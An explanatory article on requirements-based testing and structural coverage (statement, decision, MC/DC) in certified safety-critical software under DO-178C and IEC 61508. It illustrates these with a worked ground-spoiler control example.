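# Requirements-Based Testing and Structural Coverage in Certified Safety-Critical Software

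## What certified software must show, and how strict the demands are

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, shuts down chemical plants when pressure is too high, and brakes trains. Before the system enters service, its makers generally have to satisfy a standard that sets in advance the conditions for finishing the work. Civil aviation uses DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. Much of the rest of industry uses IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it.

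These standards share two ideas, requirements-based testing and structural coverage. In requirements-based testing, testers take every test's inputs and expected results from a written statement of what the software must do, never from the code. Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercised. In aviation, a certification authority judges the result, either the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The FAA approves software only for a specific product, so a developer cannot have a program certified once and then sell it as safe for any use.

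### Why approval rests on completed work and not on a failure rate

The governing US rule for large airliners is section 25.1309 of the federal airworthiness regulations. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with that rule, grades each failure condition by its effect. A catastrophic condition causes multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. A hazardous one may overload the crew so badly that they cannot be relied on to do their tasks, or may kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the crew. A major condition reduces safety margins significantly, and a minor one slightly. The circular's account of aviation history uses "safety-critical" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, for a function whose failure when needed would be catastrophic.

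The worse a failure condition's effect, the rarer the condition must be. A catastrophic condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the entire operating life of all airplanes of the type. This corresponds to an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Separately, the rule prohibits any single failure from causing a catastrophe.

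Engineers can estimate such figures for hardware because past service shows how often valves and circuits fail. Software does not wear out. A mistake in it is present from the first flight and produces the same wrong output whenever the same inputs and internal state recur. The FAA therefore distinguishes errors (mistakes in requirements, design or implementation) from failures, which errors may cause. Developers used to find errors by testing a system exhaustively. According to the circular, this may be impossible for integrated or complex systems, because nobody can determine all the states the system can enter, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

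*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for engineers and approvers, noted that the statistical methods that work well for physical devices do not apply to software, and that no feasible test programme lasts long enough to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Authorities therefore accept development assurance in place of a measured rate. Development assurance is all the planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous those actions must be.

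### From a hazard to a software level

Automatic ground spoilers are an example of how the grading works. These hinged panels on top of the wing rise after touchdown, cutting the wing's lift and putting the airplane's weight onto its wheels so that the brakes are more effective. The safety assessment begins with the function rather than the software. Assessors list the ways the function can go wrong and work out the effect of each in each phase of flight.

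One failure condition is that the spoiler panels stay down after landing. The airplane then needs more runway, and may run out of it. A working group advising the FAA had two such events in mind when it recommended a rule on cockpit alerts. In December 2010 the spoilers of American Airlines Flight 2253 failed on landing at Jackson Hole without any alert to the crew, and the airplane overran the runway. In April 2011 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 overshot the landing area at Chicago Midway after landing with its spoilers unarmed. Classifying the severity of this condition takes judgement, because the outcome depends on the runway, the weather and what the crew notices. In December 2017 the authorities of Brazil, Canada, the European Union and the United States began considering how to classify failures that send an airplane off the runway. They released CATA's *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification*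 (2024) almost seven years later.

The other obvious failure condition is that the panels rise in flight. Suppose the assessors find that full deployment just before landing would reduce lift so much that the crew could not recover. The condition is then catastrophic under the FAA's definitions because it prevents continued safe flight and landing. The same failure might be classified as less severe on an airplane with smaller panels.

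The software level depends on the worst effect that misbehaving software could have. Level A corresponds to catastrophic conditions, B to hazardous, C to major, D to minor, and E to those with no effect on safety. If the same program could leave the panels down or raise them in flight, raising them in flight is the worse effect, so the program is level A. To satisfy the ban on single failures, engineers might add a separate hydraulic valve that stays shut until a switch on the landing gear senses weight, so that a fault in the controller alone cannot raise the panels. Independent protection of this kind can sometimes justify a lower level for the software it guards against.

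All of this happens before DO-178C applies. The system-level guideline is ARP4754B, which SAE International issued in December 2023. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes how requirements flow from the aircraft to its systems and then to individual hardware and software items. The software team therefore receives a level and a set of system requirements, such as "raise the panels only if the crew has armed them and both main wheels carry weight". DO-178C does not protect against a mistake in the level. Setting the level too high wastes money. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructed the reasoning behind the standard, Holloway and Graydon (2018) pointed out that software wrongly graded D instead of A is more likely to enter service with critical errors.

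### What each level demands

DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and the evidence needed to show that they have been satisfied. An objective is a result, for example that high-level requirements comply with system requirements. The activities are suggestions, and an applicant may use others if the authority agrees. Ten tables in an annex list the objectives, the levels to which each applies, and the levels at which it requires independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author must check it. The tables cover planning; development; verification of requirements, design, and code; testing; the adequacy of that testing; configuration management (control of versions and changes); quality assurance; and liaison with the authority.

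| Software level | Worst failure condition | Probability allowed for that condition, per flight hour | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 | 2 |
| E | No safety effect | no limit | 0 | 0 |

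The probabilities apply to the failure condition of the whole system. No DO-178C objective requires a failure rate for the software, though published tables that print a rate beside each level can easily suggest otherwise. Sources also differ on how many objectives require independence. *DO-178C Guidance*, from Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, gives the same totals as other sources but lists 33, 21, 8 and 5 objectives with independence for Levels A to D, three more than the other counts at every level. Three objectives at every level cover liaison with the authority, and Rapita probably counts these as independent while the others do not.

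The largest increase is from level D to level C, which adds 36 objectives. At level D, the developer must show that the high-level requirements are sound, that the finished program satisfies them, and that it copes with abnormal inputs. The only part of the design the developer must verify is the partitioning, meaning any barriers that keep one part of the software from interfering with another. At level C, the developer must also review the low-level requirements, software architecture and source code, and the tests must execute every statement in the code.

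Level B adds only seven objectives. According to Holloway and Graydon, three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the program, three concern whether the requirements, design and code can be verified, and one requires the tests to make each decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds two more. One is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demonstration that each true-or-false term in a decision can by itself change the outcome. The other is a check on any machine code the compiler produced that has no counterpart in the source. Holloway and Graydon concluded that levels A and B differ only in the confidence they require. A level A program needs no properties beyond those of a level B program, but its developers have to supply stronger evidence, and more of that evidence has to come from someone other than the person who did the work.

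IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general, such as the system that closes a refinery's valves when a vessel overheats. Standards for particular industries, including process plants and railways, are based on it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Each SIL specifies a target rate of dangerous failures for the safety function, whereas a DO-178C level depends on the severity of the worst outcome. Developers cannot show by measurement that software meets the target rate, so the standard prescribes techniques and evidence that become more demanding as the SIL rises, much as in aviation.

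### Legal standing

No regulation requires the use of DO-178C. In the United States, the FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises it as an acceptable means, but not the only means, of showing that airborne software complies with the airworthiness regulations. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned software level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) gives DO-178C the same standing in Europe. An applicant there who uses another method must show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and must obtain EASA's approval.

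Equivalence is hard to argue when nobody has recorded what the original objectives achieve. Holloway and Graydon looked for reasons why each group of objectives should suffice for its conclusion, and often found none in either DO-178C or its explanatory companion volume. They recalled that the drafting committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why a given objective starts at one level and not another. The strictness of the levels was therefore settled by agreement among experienced people rather than derived from data on how many errors each objective prevents.

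### How the standard changed between 1982 and 2011

RTCA, a US aviation standards organisation, published the first DO-178 in 1982 and revision A in 1985; its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text under ED-12 numbers. The original sorted software into critical, essential and non-essential, and revision A used three numbered levels. Revision A also required structural testing, in which tests are written from the code, but didn't define what kind was acceptable or how much each level needed. DO-178B, a complete rewrite published in December 1992, introduced levels A to E and the annex tables and dropped structural testing. Developers now had to write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code structure those tests had reached. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce the committee's explanation for dropping structural testing. A tester who works from the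 code cannot notice a requirement that the programmer never implemented, and tends to accept the code's output as correct. If a programmer had forgotten the arming condition for the spoilers, tests written from that code would all have passed.

DO-178C, which RTCA approved in December 2011, is an update to DO-178B rather than another rewrite. The committee had instructions to keep the two compatible, and Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes the aim as modernising the text "without raising the bar", on the view that the 1992 version had struck the right balance between effort and confidence. The number of objectives for level A rose from 66 to 71, partly because the committee added to the tables a check on untraceable machine code that DO-178B had mentioned only in its text. Three supplements cover techniques that had spread since 1992, namely model-based development,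 object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof about programs), and a separate document, DO-330, covers the qualification of software tools. Under AC 20-115D, a company with sound DO-178B processes may still use them on new projects if, among other conditions, it has already used them for certified software of at least the same level and does not present the result as satisfying DO-178C.

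### The chain that defines completion

Work under DO-178C is complete when evidence connects every step from requirements to approval. The team first turns the system requirements for the software into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For levels A to C, it then develops these into low-level requirements, from which a programmer can write code directly. Some requirements emerge only during design. For example, the spoiler controller might have to ignore any wheel-load signal shorter than a tenth of a second because the sensor flickers. This does not come from a higher requirement, so it is a derived requirement, and the team must send it to the safety assessors, who can judge whether the delay creates a new hazard. Recorded links, known as traceability, let a reviewer follow each requirement to its code and tests, and follow the code back to its requirements.

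Testers then write and run tests based on the requirements, covering both normal and abnormal inputs. Requirements coverage analysis comes first and checks whether every requirement has adequate tests. Structural coverage analysis then records which parts of the code those tests exercised, to the degree required at the software's level; level D has no structural coverage objective. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that the second analysis is needed because the written requirements may be incomplete or too coarse to capture everything the code does, and tests derived from them cannot reveal behaviour the requirements don't mention. Suppose a programmer left in a routine that raises the spoilers for a workshop check. No requirement mentions the routine, so no test calls it, and structural coverage analysis would show it as code that never ran.

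The team must explain every such gap. If it missed a test or left a requirement unwritten, it supplies what is missing and writes new tests from the requirements, never from the code. It must remove dead code, which no requirement accounts for. Deactivated code, which the developer keeps on purpose but does not use in this configuration, may stay if the developer justifies it. The applicant also resolves or justifies each open problem report, which records a known fault, and submits the evidence to the authority for approval.

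The chain establishes correctness, meaning that the program does what its requirements state and, as far as the analyses can reveal, nothing else. Holloway and Graydon observed that DO-178C infers safety from premises that concern only correctness. They accept this inference in aviation because a separate safety process supports the requirements and reviews the derived ones, but they warn that software developers who write their own requirements would not be well served by adopting DO-178C alone. If the system requirements for the spoilers had omitted the weight-on-wheels condition, a program that raised the panels in flight could satisfy every level A objective.

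## Writing testable requirements and deriving tests from them

Testers compare a program with its requirements, so their tests can be no better than those requirements. A requirement is verifiable if someone who has never seen the code can tell from it which test results would show compliance and which would not. "The spoilers shall extend promptly after landing" is not verifiable, because one tester might allow half a second and another two seconds, and neither could tell which signal marks the landing. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the aim as a finite list of behaviours and features, each worded so that somebody can verify it. Testing against such a list is feasible, and testers can draft their tests while others are still writing the requirements.

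Published descriptions of real systems often fall short of this. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* examined how the Airbus A320's flight crew manual described its brakes, spoilers and thrust reversers. The manual used "low" and "insufficient" pressure without noting that they meant the same thing. It joined conditions with "and" and "or", often without brackets to show how to group them. Where it said something happened "when" a pilot pulled a lever, readers could not tell whether the lever's position mattered or only the act of moving it. The manual serves pilots rather than programmers, but software requirements can have the same faults.

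The entry on ground spoilers is an example. As the manual groups its terms, armed spoilers extend when all thrust levers are at idle, and selecting reverse thrust extends the spoilers whether or not they are armed. Ladkin's diagram of the entry shows them extending only when armed. A tester would need to know which reading Airbus intended before writing an expected result.

### A rule for the ground spoilers

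One small rule is enough to follow the work from requirement to test:

*Extend the ground spoilers only if they are armed AND ((the left gear is loaded AND the right gear is loaded) OR the wheels are spinning above 72 knots).*

This simplifies the A320's logic of the early 1990s, which Polish investigators described in their report on the 1993 Warsaw accident (transcribed by the University of Bielefeld, 1996). Once selected, the spoilers extended if the airplane's weight had compressed the shock absorbers of both main landing gears, or if wheel speed was above 72 knots at both gears. Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.

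The simplified rule leaves out the thrust levers, so spoilers that the crew armed before take-off would rise during the take-off run. The rule is therefore safe only if crews arm the spoilers solely for landing. No test derived from the rule would reveal the omission. In the rule, "wheel speed" means the lower of the speeds measured at the two main gears, so a single sensor stuck at a high reading cannot raise the spoilers in flight.

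A software team might turn the rule into three high-level requirements (HLRs). Every figure except the 72 knots is illustrative.

- HLR-1: The software shall command the ground spoilers to extend while they are armed and either both main landing gears are loaded or the wheel speed is above 72 knots. At all other times it shall command them to retract.
- HLR-2: The software shall issue the extend command within 200 milliseconds of its inputs first meeting HLR-1, provided that they continue to meet it.
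- HLR-3: The software shall treat a gear whose load signal has failed as not loaded. It shall treat a wheel speed that the sensor marks as failed, or that lies outside the range 0 to 250 knots, as not above 72 knots.

HLR-1 departs from the wording of the rule because "only if" doesn't require the spoilers to rise, so a program that always kept them down would comply with the original rule. HLR-3 keeps the spoilers down when an input is in doubt, because raising them in flight is a worse failure than failing to raise them.

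"Loaded" and "wheel speed" in these requirements refer to sensor readings, which are the software's only information about the runway. Ladkin recommended giving each quantity outside the computer a different name from the sensed value that represents it, because the two can differ.

### Two levels, and why authorities discourage merging them

High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements (LLRs) state how its parts will do it. For HLR-3, an LLR might specify which part of the sensor's message marks a failure and what value the program substitutes. Each level normally has more requirements than the one above it.

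DO-178C permits a single level of requirements where programmers can write code directly from the high-level requirements, which must then satisfy the objectives for both levels. HLR-1 is almost detailed enough for this. The provision suits very simple programs, but some applicants also used it for complex ones, putting high-level and low-level requirements in one document without identifying or linking the two levels. Some discovered late in their projects that they could not show compliance and had to repeat work.

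In 2003 the Certification Authorities Software Team responded with a position paper, CAST-15, that advised against merging high-level and low-level requirements. EASA's *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a draft memorandum on applying DO-178B, makes the same case in detail. Its concerns include testing and maintenance. Many high-level requirements need a test of the complete software on its hardware, where testers typically cannot verify low-level requirements. An engineer who changes one requirement years later also needs to know which others depend on it, and a merged document without links doesn't show this. EASA conceded that an applicant who merges the levels may eventually show compliance, but expected the software to be harder to maintain.

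Neither paper is binding. DO-178C kept the provision for a single level of requirements and added a note that an applicant may have to justify using it. In model-based development, engineers draw a model from which a tool may generate code. The supplement DO-331 treats the requirements from which they build the model as high-level and those inside the model as low-level.

### Why derived requirements go back to the safety assessment

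EASA also warned that merging can hide derived requirements, such as the one that makes the spoiler controller ignore a flickering gear sensor. Suppose the program reads the sensors every 20 milliseconds and must ignore any "loaded" signal shorter than 100 milliseconds. A signal just under that limit can appear in five consecutive readings, so the designer writes a low-level requirement, LLR-4, that a gear counts as loaded only after six consecutive "loaded" readings. In a merged list, LLR-4 would look like any other requirement, and the developers might not think to send it to the safety assessors.

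The filter's delay usually matters little, since an airplane at 130 knots covers about seven metres in a tenth of a second. It matters more in a bouncing landing. If one gear's signal drops out every 80 milliseconds, the count restarts each time and the gever never registers as loaded. The panels would then depend entirely on wheel speed, and wheels may be slow to spin up on a flooded runway. HLR-2 allows this, because its time limit applies only while the inputs continue to meet HLR-1. An assessor who knows how airplanes land should consider bounces, since a programmer smoothing a noisy signal has little reason to think of them.

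The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, describes how DO-178C tightened this step. Developers must now record why each derived requirement exists and send it to the system engineers as well as the safety assessors. The guide tells FAA engineers to look for an explicit reply. DO-178C also defines derived requirements more precisely, and the definition covers behaviour beyond what the higher-level requirements specify. If HLR-3 had mentioned only "implausible" wheel speeds and a designer had chosen the 250-knot limit, that limit would need the same scrutiny.

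### Linking requirements, code and tests

A trace table for the spoiler software could look like this, with the tests numbered as in the next table.

| High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Code | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLR-1, when to extend | LLR-1: the command for each combination of the four true-or-false inputs | `spoiler_command` | T1–T7 |
| HLR-2, response time | LLR-2: run the spoiler routines every 20 milliseconds | `scheduler` | T12 |
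| HLR-3, failed inputs | LLR-3: check the status and range of each input | `check_inputs` | T8–T10 |
| None (derived) | LLR-4: count a gear as loaded after six consecutive readings | `filter_gear` | T11 |

Reading the table from left to right shows whether the team has implemented and tested every requirement, and reading it from right to left shows whether every routine implements a requirement. A routine missing from the table would be code without a requirement. The empty cell in the last row makes the derived requirement visible. These are the three uses of traceability in the official clarifications of DO-178B, which EASA reprints. The clarifications leave the format to the developer, although a table like this one has worked well on many projects.

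They also let the developer choose how fine the links should be. A link from a requirement to a module of 5,000 lines is little help to a reviewer, while links to every line are hard to maintain. According to the FAA, DO-178C made trace data a separate item that developers must produce, and made explicit that test links run from requirements to test cases, then to test procedures, and then to results.

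Links also help engineers find what a change affects, but they can miss some effects. If a new sensor flickers for longer, the designer might raise the filter from six readings to ten. The table shows that `filter_gear` and T11 need attention. But the first reading may come 20 milliseconds after the signal changes, and the tenth comes 180 milliseconds after that, so the software would use all 200 milliseconds allowed by HLR-2 before computing anything. Because LLR-4 has no parent, no link in the table leads from it to HLR-2. An engineer would find the conflict only by rerunning T12 or reading a recorded explanation of why six readings were acceptable.

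### Deriving the tests

DO-178C defines a test case as a set of inputs, execution conditions and expected results developed for a particular objective, such as exercising a particular path through the program. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of the standard's publishers, thinks test cases should come from requirements at every software level from A to D. Its informational paper *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022) rejects the view, held by some in the industry, that the path example might permit tests written from the code.

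For numerical inputs, the tester divides the values into equivalence classes, in which testing any one value should be as good as testing another. Wheel speed has four classes: below 0, from 0 to 72, above 72 and up to 250, and above 250 knots. Under DO-178C, testers use the valid classes and their boundaries for normal-range tests and the invalid classes for robustness tests.

Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a US Navy report, worked out the mathematical assumptions behind equivalence classes. The classes must together include every possible value, and no value may belong to two of them. Grouping values by closeness does not achieve this. If speeds within two knots of each other counted as equivalent, 71 would be equivalent to 73 and 73 to 75, but 71 would not be equivalent to 75. Cantone suggested treating two inputs as equivalent if they send the program along the same path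 through the code. This produces proper classes, but a tester needs the code to apply it. Requirements-based testing must instead treat two values as equivalent if the requirement prescribes the same response to both. The tester then assumes that the program treats them alike, but if a programmer typed 27 for 72, the program would treat values between 27 and 72 differently from the rest of their class.

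| Test | Armed | Left gear | Right gear | Wheel speed (knots) | Expected command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Yes | Loaded | Loaded | 40.0 | Extend |
| T2 | Yes | Not loaded | Not loaded | 130.0 | Extend |
| T3 | Yes | Loaded | Not loaded | 40.0 | Retract |
| T4 | No | Loaded | Loaded | 130.0 | Retract |
| T5 | Yes | Not loaded | Not loaded | 71.9 | Retract |
| T6 | Yes | Not loaded | Not loaded | 72.0 | Retract |
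| T7 | Yes | Not loaded | Not loaded | 72.1 | Extend |
| T8 | Yes | Not loaded | Not loaded | 250.1 | Retract |
| T9 | Yes | Signal failed | Loaded | 40.0 | Retract |
| T10 | Signal failed | Loaded | Loaded | 130.0 | Retract |
| T11 | Yes | Loaded for five readings, then a sixth | Loaded | 40.0 | Retract until the sixth reading, then extend |
| T12 | Yes | Becomes loaded | Becomes loaded | 40.0 | Extend within 200 milliseconds |

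T1 to T4 use ordinary values. T5 to T7 test the boundary, assuming a sensor that reports speed in steps of 0.1 knots. If the programmer wrote "at least 72" instead of "above 72", only T6 fails. T6 and T7 together determine the threshold of any simple comparison. T5 catches a program that extends the spoilers at any speed other than exactly 72, which would pass T6 and T7. With both gears loaded, the spoilers extend at any valid speed, so the gears must be unloaded in all three tests for the result to depend on the threshold.

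The four true-or-false inputs in HLR-1 have sixteen combinations, five of which should extend the spoilers. A note in DO-178B suggested MC/DC as a way to choose tests of logic, but DO-178C deleted it. The FAA guide now leaves the method to the developer, but unless the developer justifies another approach, the reviewing engineer must establish that the tests cover all the conditions and their combinations. Sixteen tests take little effort, but a decision with twelve inputs has 4,096 combinations, so its developer will want to justify a smaller set.

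T8 to T10 are robustness tests, which check the response to abnormal inputs and are also derived from requirements. DO-178C added a note that testers cannot fully satisfy the robustness criteria if the requirements do not specify a response to abnormal conditions. For T10, a tester who wants to simulate a failed arming signal looks for the expected result and finds that HLR-3 covers only the gears and the wheel speed. The tester must not run the program and record its output as the expected result. Instead, the team adds a sentence to HLR-3, "The software shall treat a failed arming signal as not armed", and derives T10 from it.

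T11 and T12 test timing. T11 needs a sequence of readings because a single set of inputs cannot exercise a counter. T12 checks the total delay from input to command.

Testers write down the expected results before running a test because people readily accept a plausible output. Suppose the program extends the spoilers at 72.0 knots. A tester who sees that result first may decide that 72 is close enough, or misread HLR-1 to match. If the tester has already written "retract" as the expected result, they have to explain the discrepancy. Under DO-178C, any discrepancy goes into a problem report.

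### Where the tests run

DO-178C describes three types of testing. Low-level tests check individual components against the low-level requirements, often on an ordinary computer. Software integration tests check how components work together. Hardware/software integration tests run the program on the target computer, the type used in the aircraft.

Each setting can expose mistakes that the others miss. Suppose `check_inputs` passes on the wheel speed in metres per second, but `spoiler_command` expects knots. Each routine may pass its own low-level tests, because each tester supplies the units the routine's author intended. When the routines run together, T2 fails because a speed of 130 knots arrives as 66.9, which is below 72, so the spoilers stay down.

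In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, an expert at the verification company Verocel, discussed tools that extract each function from the program and generate substitutes for everything around it. He considered this fine for individual functions, but said it leaves a big hole in checking how functions depend on each other's code and data. T12 needs the target computer, because a desktop machine would give no useful evidence about its response time.

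A team does not need to run every test in all three settings. If an integration test already verifies a low-level requirement and provides the necessary coverage, the team does not have to repeat the test at the lower level. DO-178C also lets applicants claim credit for tests that system engineers run on the complete equipment. According to the FAA, the reviewing engineer must check those tests against DO-178C's own objectives, even if they have already been approved under the system-level guideline.

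### When analysis or review can replace a test

Some requirements concern a worst case that testers cannot reliably produce. When a realistic test cannot verify a requirement, DO-178C allows other evidence if the applicant justifies its use. A standard example is the worst-case use of the stack, an area of memory a program uses for temporary data. If the stack overflows, the program may overwrite other data or jump to a meaningless address.

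EASA describes two ways to find out how much stack a program needs. Testers can fill the stack memory with a known pattern, run tests that force heavy use, and see how much of the pattern is left. But except in simple programs, they may not know which sequence of events uses the most stack. Analysts can instead work out which functions call which, find how much stack each function needs, and add up the largest possible total for each task. This covers sequences that no tester thought of, but an analyst who works from source code must allow for stack use that the compiler adds and the source code doesn't show.

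For level A software, EASA did not consider such calculations always sufficient, because a hardware fault or a corrupted memory cell could cause an overflow that the analysis had ruled out. In such cases, the program may need a monitor that detects overflows in flight. EASA wanted the requirements to specify the monitor and its response. Testers can then trigger an overflow deliberately and check the response.

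Review is enough to verify some static properties. If a requirement places the 72-knot threshold in read-only memory, a reviewer can confirm this from the program's memory map, and running the program would add little.

### Checking that the tests cover the requirements

Requirements coverage analysis has to show that every requirement has test cases and that those cases meet the criteria for normal-range and robustness testing. It applies to high-level requirements at levels A to D and to low-level requirements at levels A to C. *Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* (Chen, 2023) describes a procedure that usually has to be done by hand. For each requirement, the analyst finds its tests in the trace table, then lists the points in the requirement that need testing, such as value ranges, boundaries, abnormal values, behaviour over several cycles, and permitted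 and forbidden changes of state. Every point needs at least one test. If the requirement is unclear about a point, the team clarifies it before adding the test. The analyst repeats the procedure separately for each level.

Applying this to HLR-3 reveals gaps that the trace table does not show. The table links HLR-3 to three tests, so a tool that only counts links would report it as covered. But HLR-3, as amended, contains six points: a failed signal from the left gear, the right gear or the arming lever; a speed marked as failed; a speed below 0; and a speed above 250. T8 to T10 cover only three. The tester adds T13 for the right gear, T14 for the failed speed sensor and T15 for a reading of -0.1 knots. For HLR-1, T1 to T7 include only five of the sixteen combinations, so the tester must add the other eleven or justify a smaller set.

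### Common failures and how reviewers notice them

Vagueness is the easiest flaw to catch in a requirement, provided that testers start early. If a tester has to ask the requirement's author a question before writing an expected result, the requirement is vague. If testing starts only after the code exists, the tester can answer the question by looking at what the program does, and the vague requirement goes unnoticed and uncorrected.

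Some teams write their low-level requirements from finished code, or in pseudo-code, which closely resembles program code. EASA devoted a chapter of its memorandum to the practice. If the pseudo-code contains the mistake "at least 72", the source code will match it, and so will a test that expects the spoilers to extend at 72.0 knots. A reviewer who compares the pseudo-code with the source code will find no difference. Structural coverage also loses its value, because tests written to follow the pseudo-code reach every part of each module, and can reach even parts that could never run in the complete program. Signs of the practice include requirements that match the code almost line for line, a whole module presented as one requirement, and coverage that reaches 100 per cent with no gaps to explain.

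EASA accepted some use of pseudo-code alongside real requirements, for instance to make an if-then-else structure easier to follow, but asked for extra analysis. One concern was pseudo-code with no "else" branch. If the pseudo-code sets the command to "extend" when HLR-1's conditions hold but doesn't cover other cases, the spoilers may stay up when the conditions no longer hold, which HLR-1's second sentence rules out.

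Expected results copied from the program's output are harder to detect, because every test passes. A reviewer can check the dates in the configuration records and ask for an explanation if the expected results first appeared after the first run. Unusual precision is another clue, such as an expected speed of 66.87777 knots where the requirement gives a tolerance of one knot. The most direct check is to recalculate a sample of expected results from the requirements without looking at the recorded ones. Independence also helps, because a tester who did not write the code has less reason to trust it.

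A trace link can be recorded even when the items it connects have no real relationship. A team under pressure may link a leftover routine to the nearest requirement, or link T1 to HLR-3 only because HLR-3 lacked a test. A tool can confirm that every cell in the trace table is filled, but only a person who reads both ends of a link can tell whether the test would fail if the program violated the requirement. The number of links can also signal a problem. The FAA guide treats one system requirement linked to an inordinate number of software requirements as a sign that the team has skipped a step of refinement.

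### Why full requirements coverage is still not a thorough test

Even when a team avoids all these failures, tests that cover every requirement may not test the software thoroughly, because the requirements may be incomplete or too coarse, or the code may do something unintended. Hayhurst and colleagues give these three reasons for also measuring structural coverage. Incompleteness is hard to avoid, because programmers almost always create structure that nobody could predict from the top-level specification. Derived requirements record that structure only if someone writes them. If the programmer had added the six-reading filter without writing LLR-4, there would be no T11. An analyst checking requirements coverage would find no gap, because that analysis starts from the documents. T12 would still pass, since the filter takes at most 120 of the permitted 200 milliseconds.

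Two programmers can implement a coarse low-level requirement differently, and the tester may not know which version was written. The tutorial's example is a requirement to monitor a stop light. One program reads the red lamp directly, while another reports red if neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The tutorial treats the two as equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is always lit. If all three lamps fail, the second program reports a red light and the first does not. A tester working from the one-line requirement has no particular reason to try that case.

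Tests can miss unintended code even in a routine they run. Suppose a programmer, while debugging, added a line that raises the spoilers whenever the wheel speed reads exactly 99.9 knots, whether or not they are armed, and forgot to remove it. The tests with the spoilers disarmed use 40 and 130 knots, with 130 representing the equivalence class of all valid speeds above 72. All the tests would pass and requirements coverage would be complete without the line being detected.

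## Measuring which code the tests have exercised

Structural coverage analysis can find the forgotten debugging line, but how easily depends on how the programmer wrote it. If it is a separate statement, such as `if speed = 99.9 then command := extend`, the assignment never runs because no test uses that speed, and even the weakest coverage measure reveals it. If the programmer instead added `or speed = 99.9` to the expression that computes the command, every line runs in every test. Only a measure that checks the separate terms in the expression will show that the added term was never true.

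A condition is a single true-or-false term, such as "armed" or "wheel speed above 72 knots". A decision is an expression made of one condition, or several joined by operators such as "and" and "or".

### What each measure requires

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision to come out both true and false. Condition coverage requires every condition to take both values, regardless of the decision's outcome. Condition/decision coverage combines condition coverage with decision coverage. MC/DC also requires the tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. Multiple condition coverage requires every combination of condition values.

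Hayhurst and colleagues compare these measures on the decision (A or B). The table below extends their comparison, with TF meaning a test where A is true and B is false.

| Measure | A smallest set of tests | Wrong code that would also pass | Software levels that require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | TT | A and B | A, B, C |
| Decision | TF, FF | A alone | A, B |
| Condition | TF, FT | Always true | None |
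| Condition/decision | TT, FF | A alone; B alone; A and B | None |
| MC/DC | TF, FT, FF | A or B, but not both | A |
| Multiple condition | TT, TF, FT, FF | None | None |

Statement coverage needs only one test that makes the decision true, so that the statement depending on it runs. Glenford Myers, author of a classic testing textbook, called this criterion so weak that people generally consider it useless. The two tests for decision coverage leave B false throughout, so they would not detect that the programmer had omitted B. The condition coverage tests never make the decision false. With condition/decision coverage, A and B can change together, and then the tests don't show which one affected the decision.

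For the decision "A or B", MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. TF (A true, B false) and FF differ only in A, FT and FF differ only in B, and the outcome changes in each pair. None of these tests makes both conditions true, so code that mistakenly used an exclusive "or", which is false when both are true, would still pass.

### The spoiler rule worked in full

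Let A now mean that the spoilers are armed, L and R that the left and right gears are loaded, and W that the wheel speed is above 72 knots. The decision in HLR-1 is then A and ((L and R) or W). Its four conditions have sixteen combinations of values, but five tests achieve MC/DC.

| Test (A, L, R, W) | Command | Differs from | Only in |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTTF | Extend | | |
| FTTF | Retract | TTTF | A |
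| TFTF | Retract | TTTF | L |
| TTFF | Retract | TTTF | R |
| TFTT | Extend | TFTF | W |

Each row after the first forms a pair with the earlier test named in its third column. For instance, the pair TTTF and FTTF shows that arming affects the command, because only the arming input differs between the two tests and the command changes.

TTTF and FTTF alone also achieve decision coverage, which would be enough at level B. Suppose the programmer typed "L or R" instead of "L and R", so that the spoilers can extend with only one gear loaded. Both tests would still pass, but TFTF would fail because the wrong program extends the spoilers when only the right gear is on the ground.

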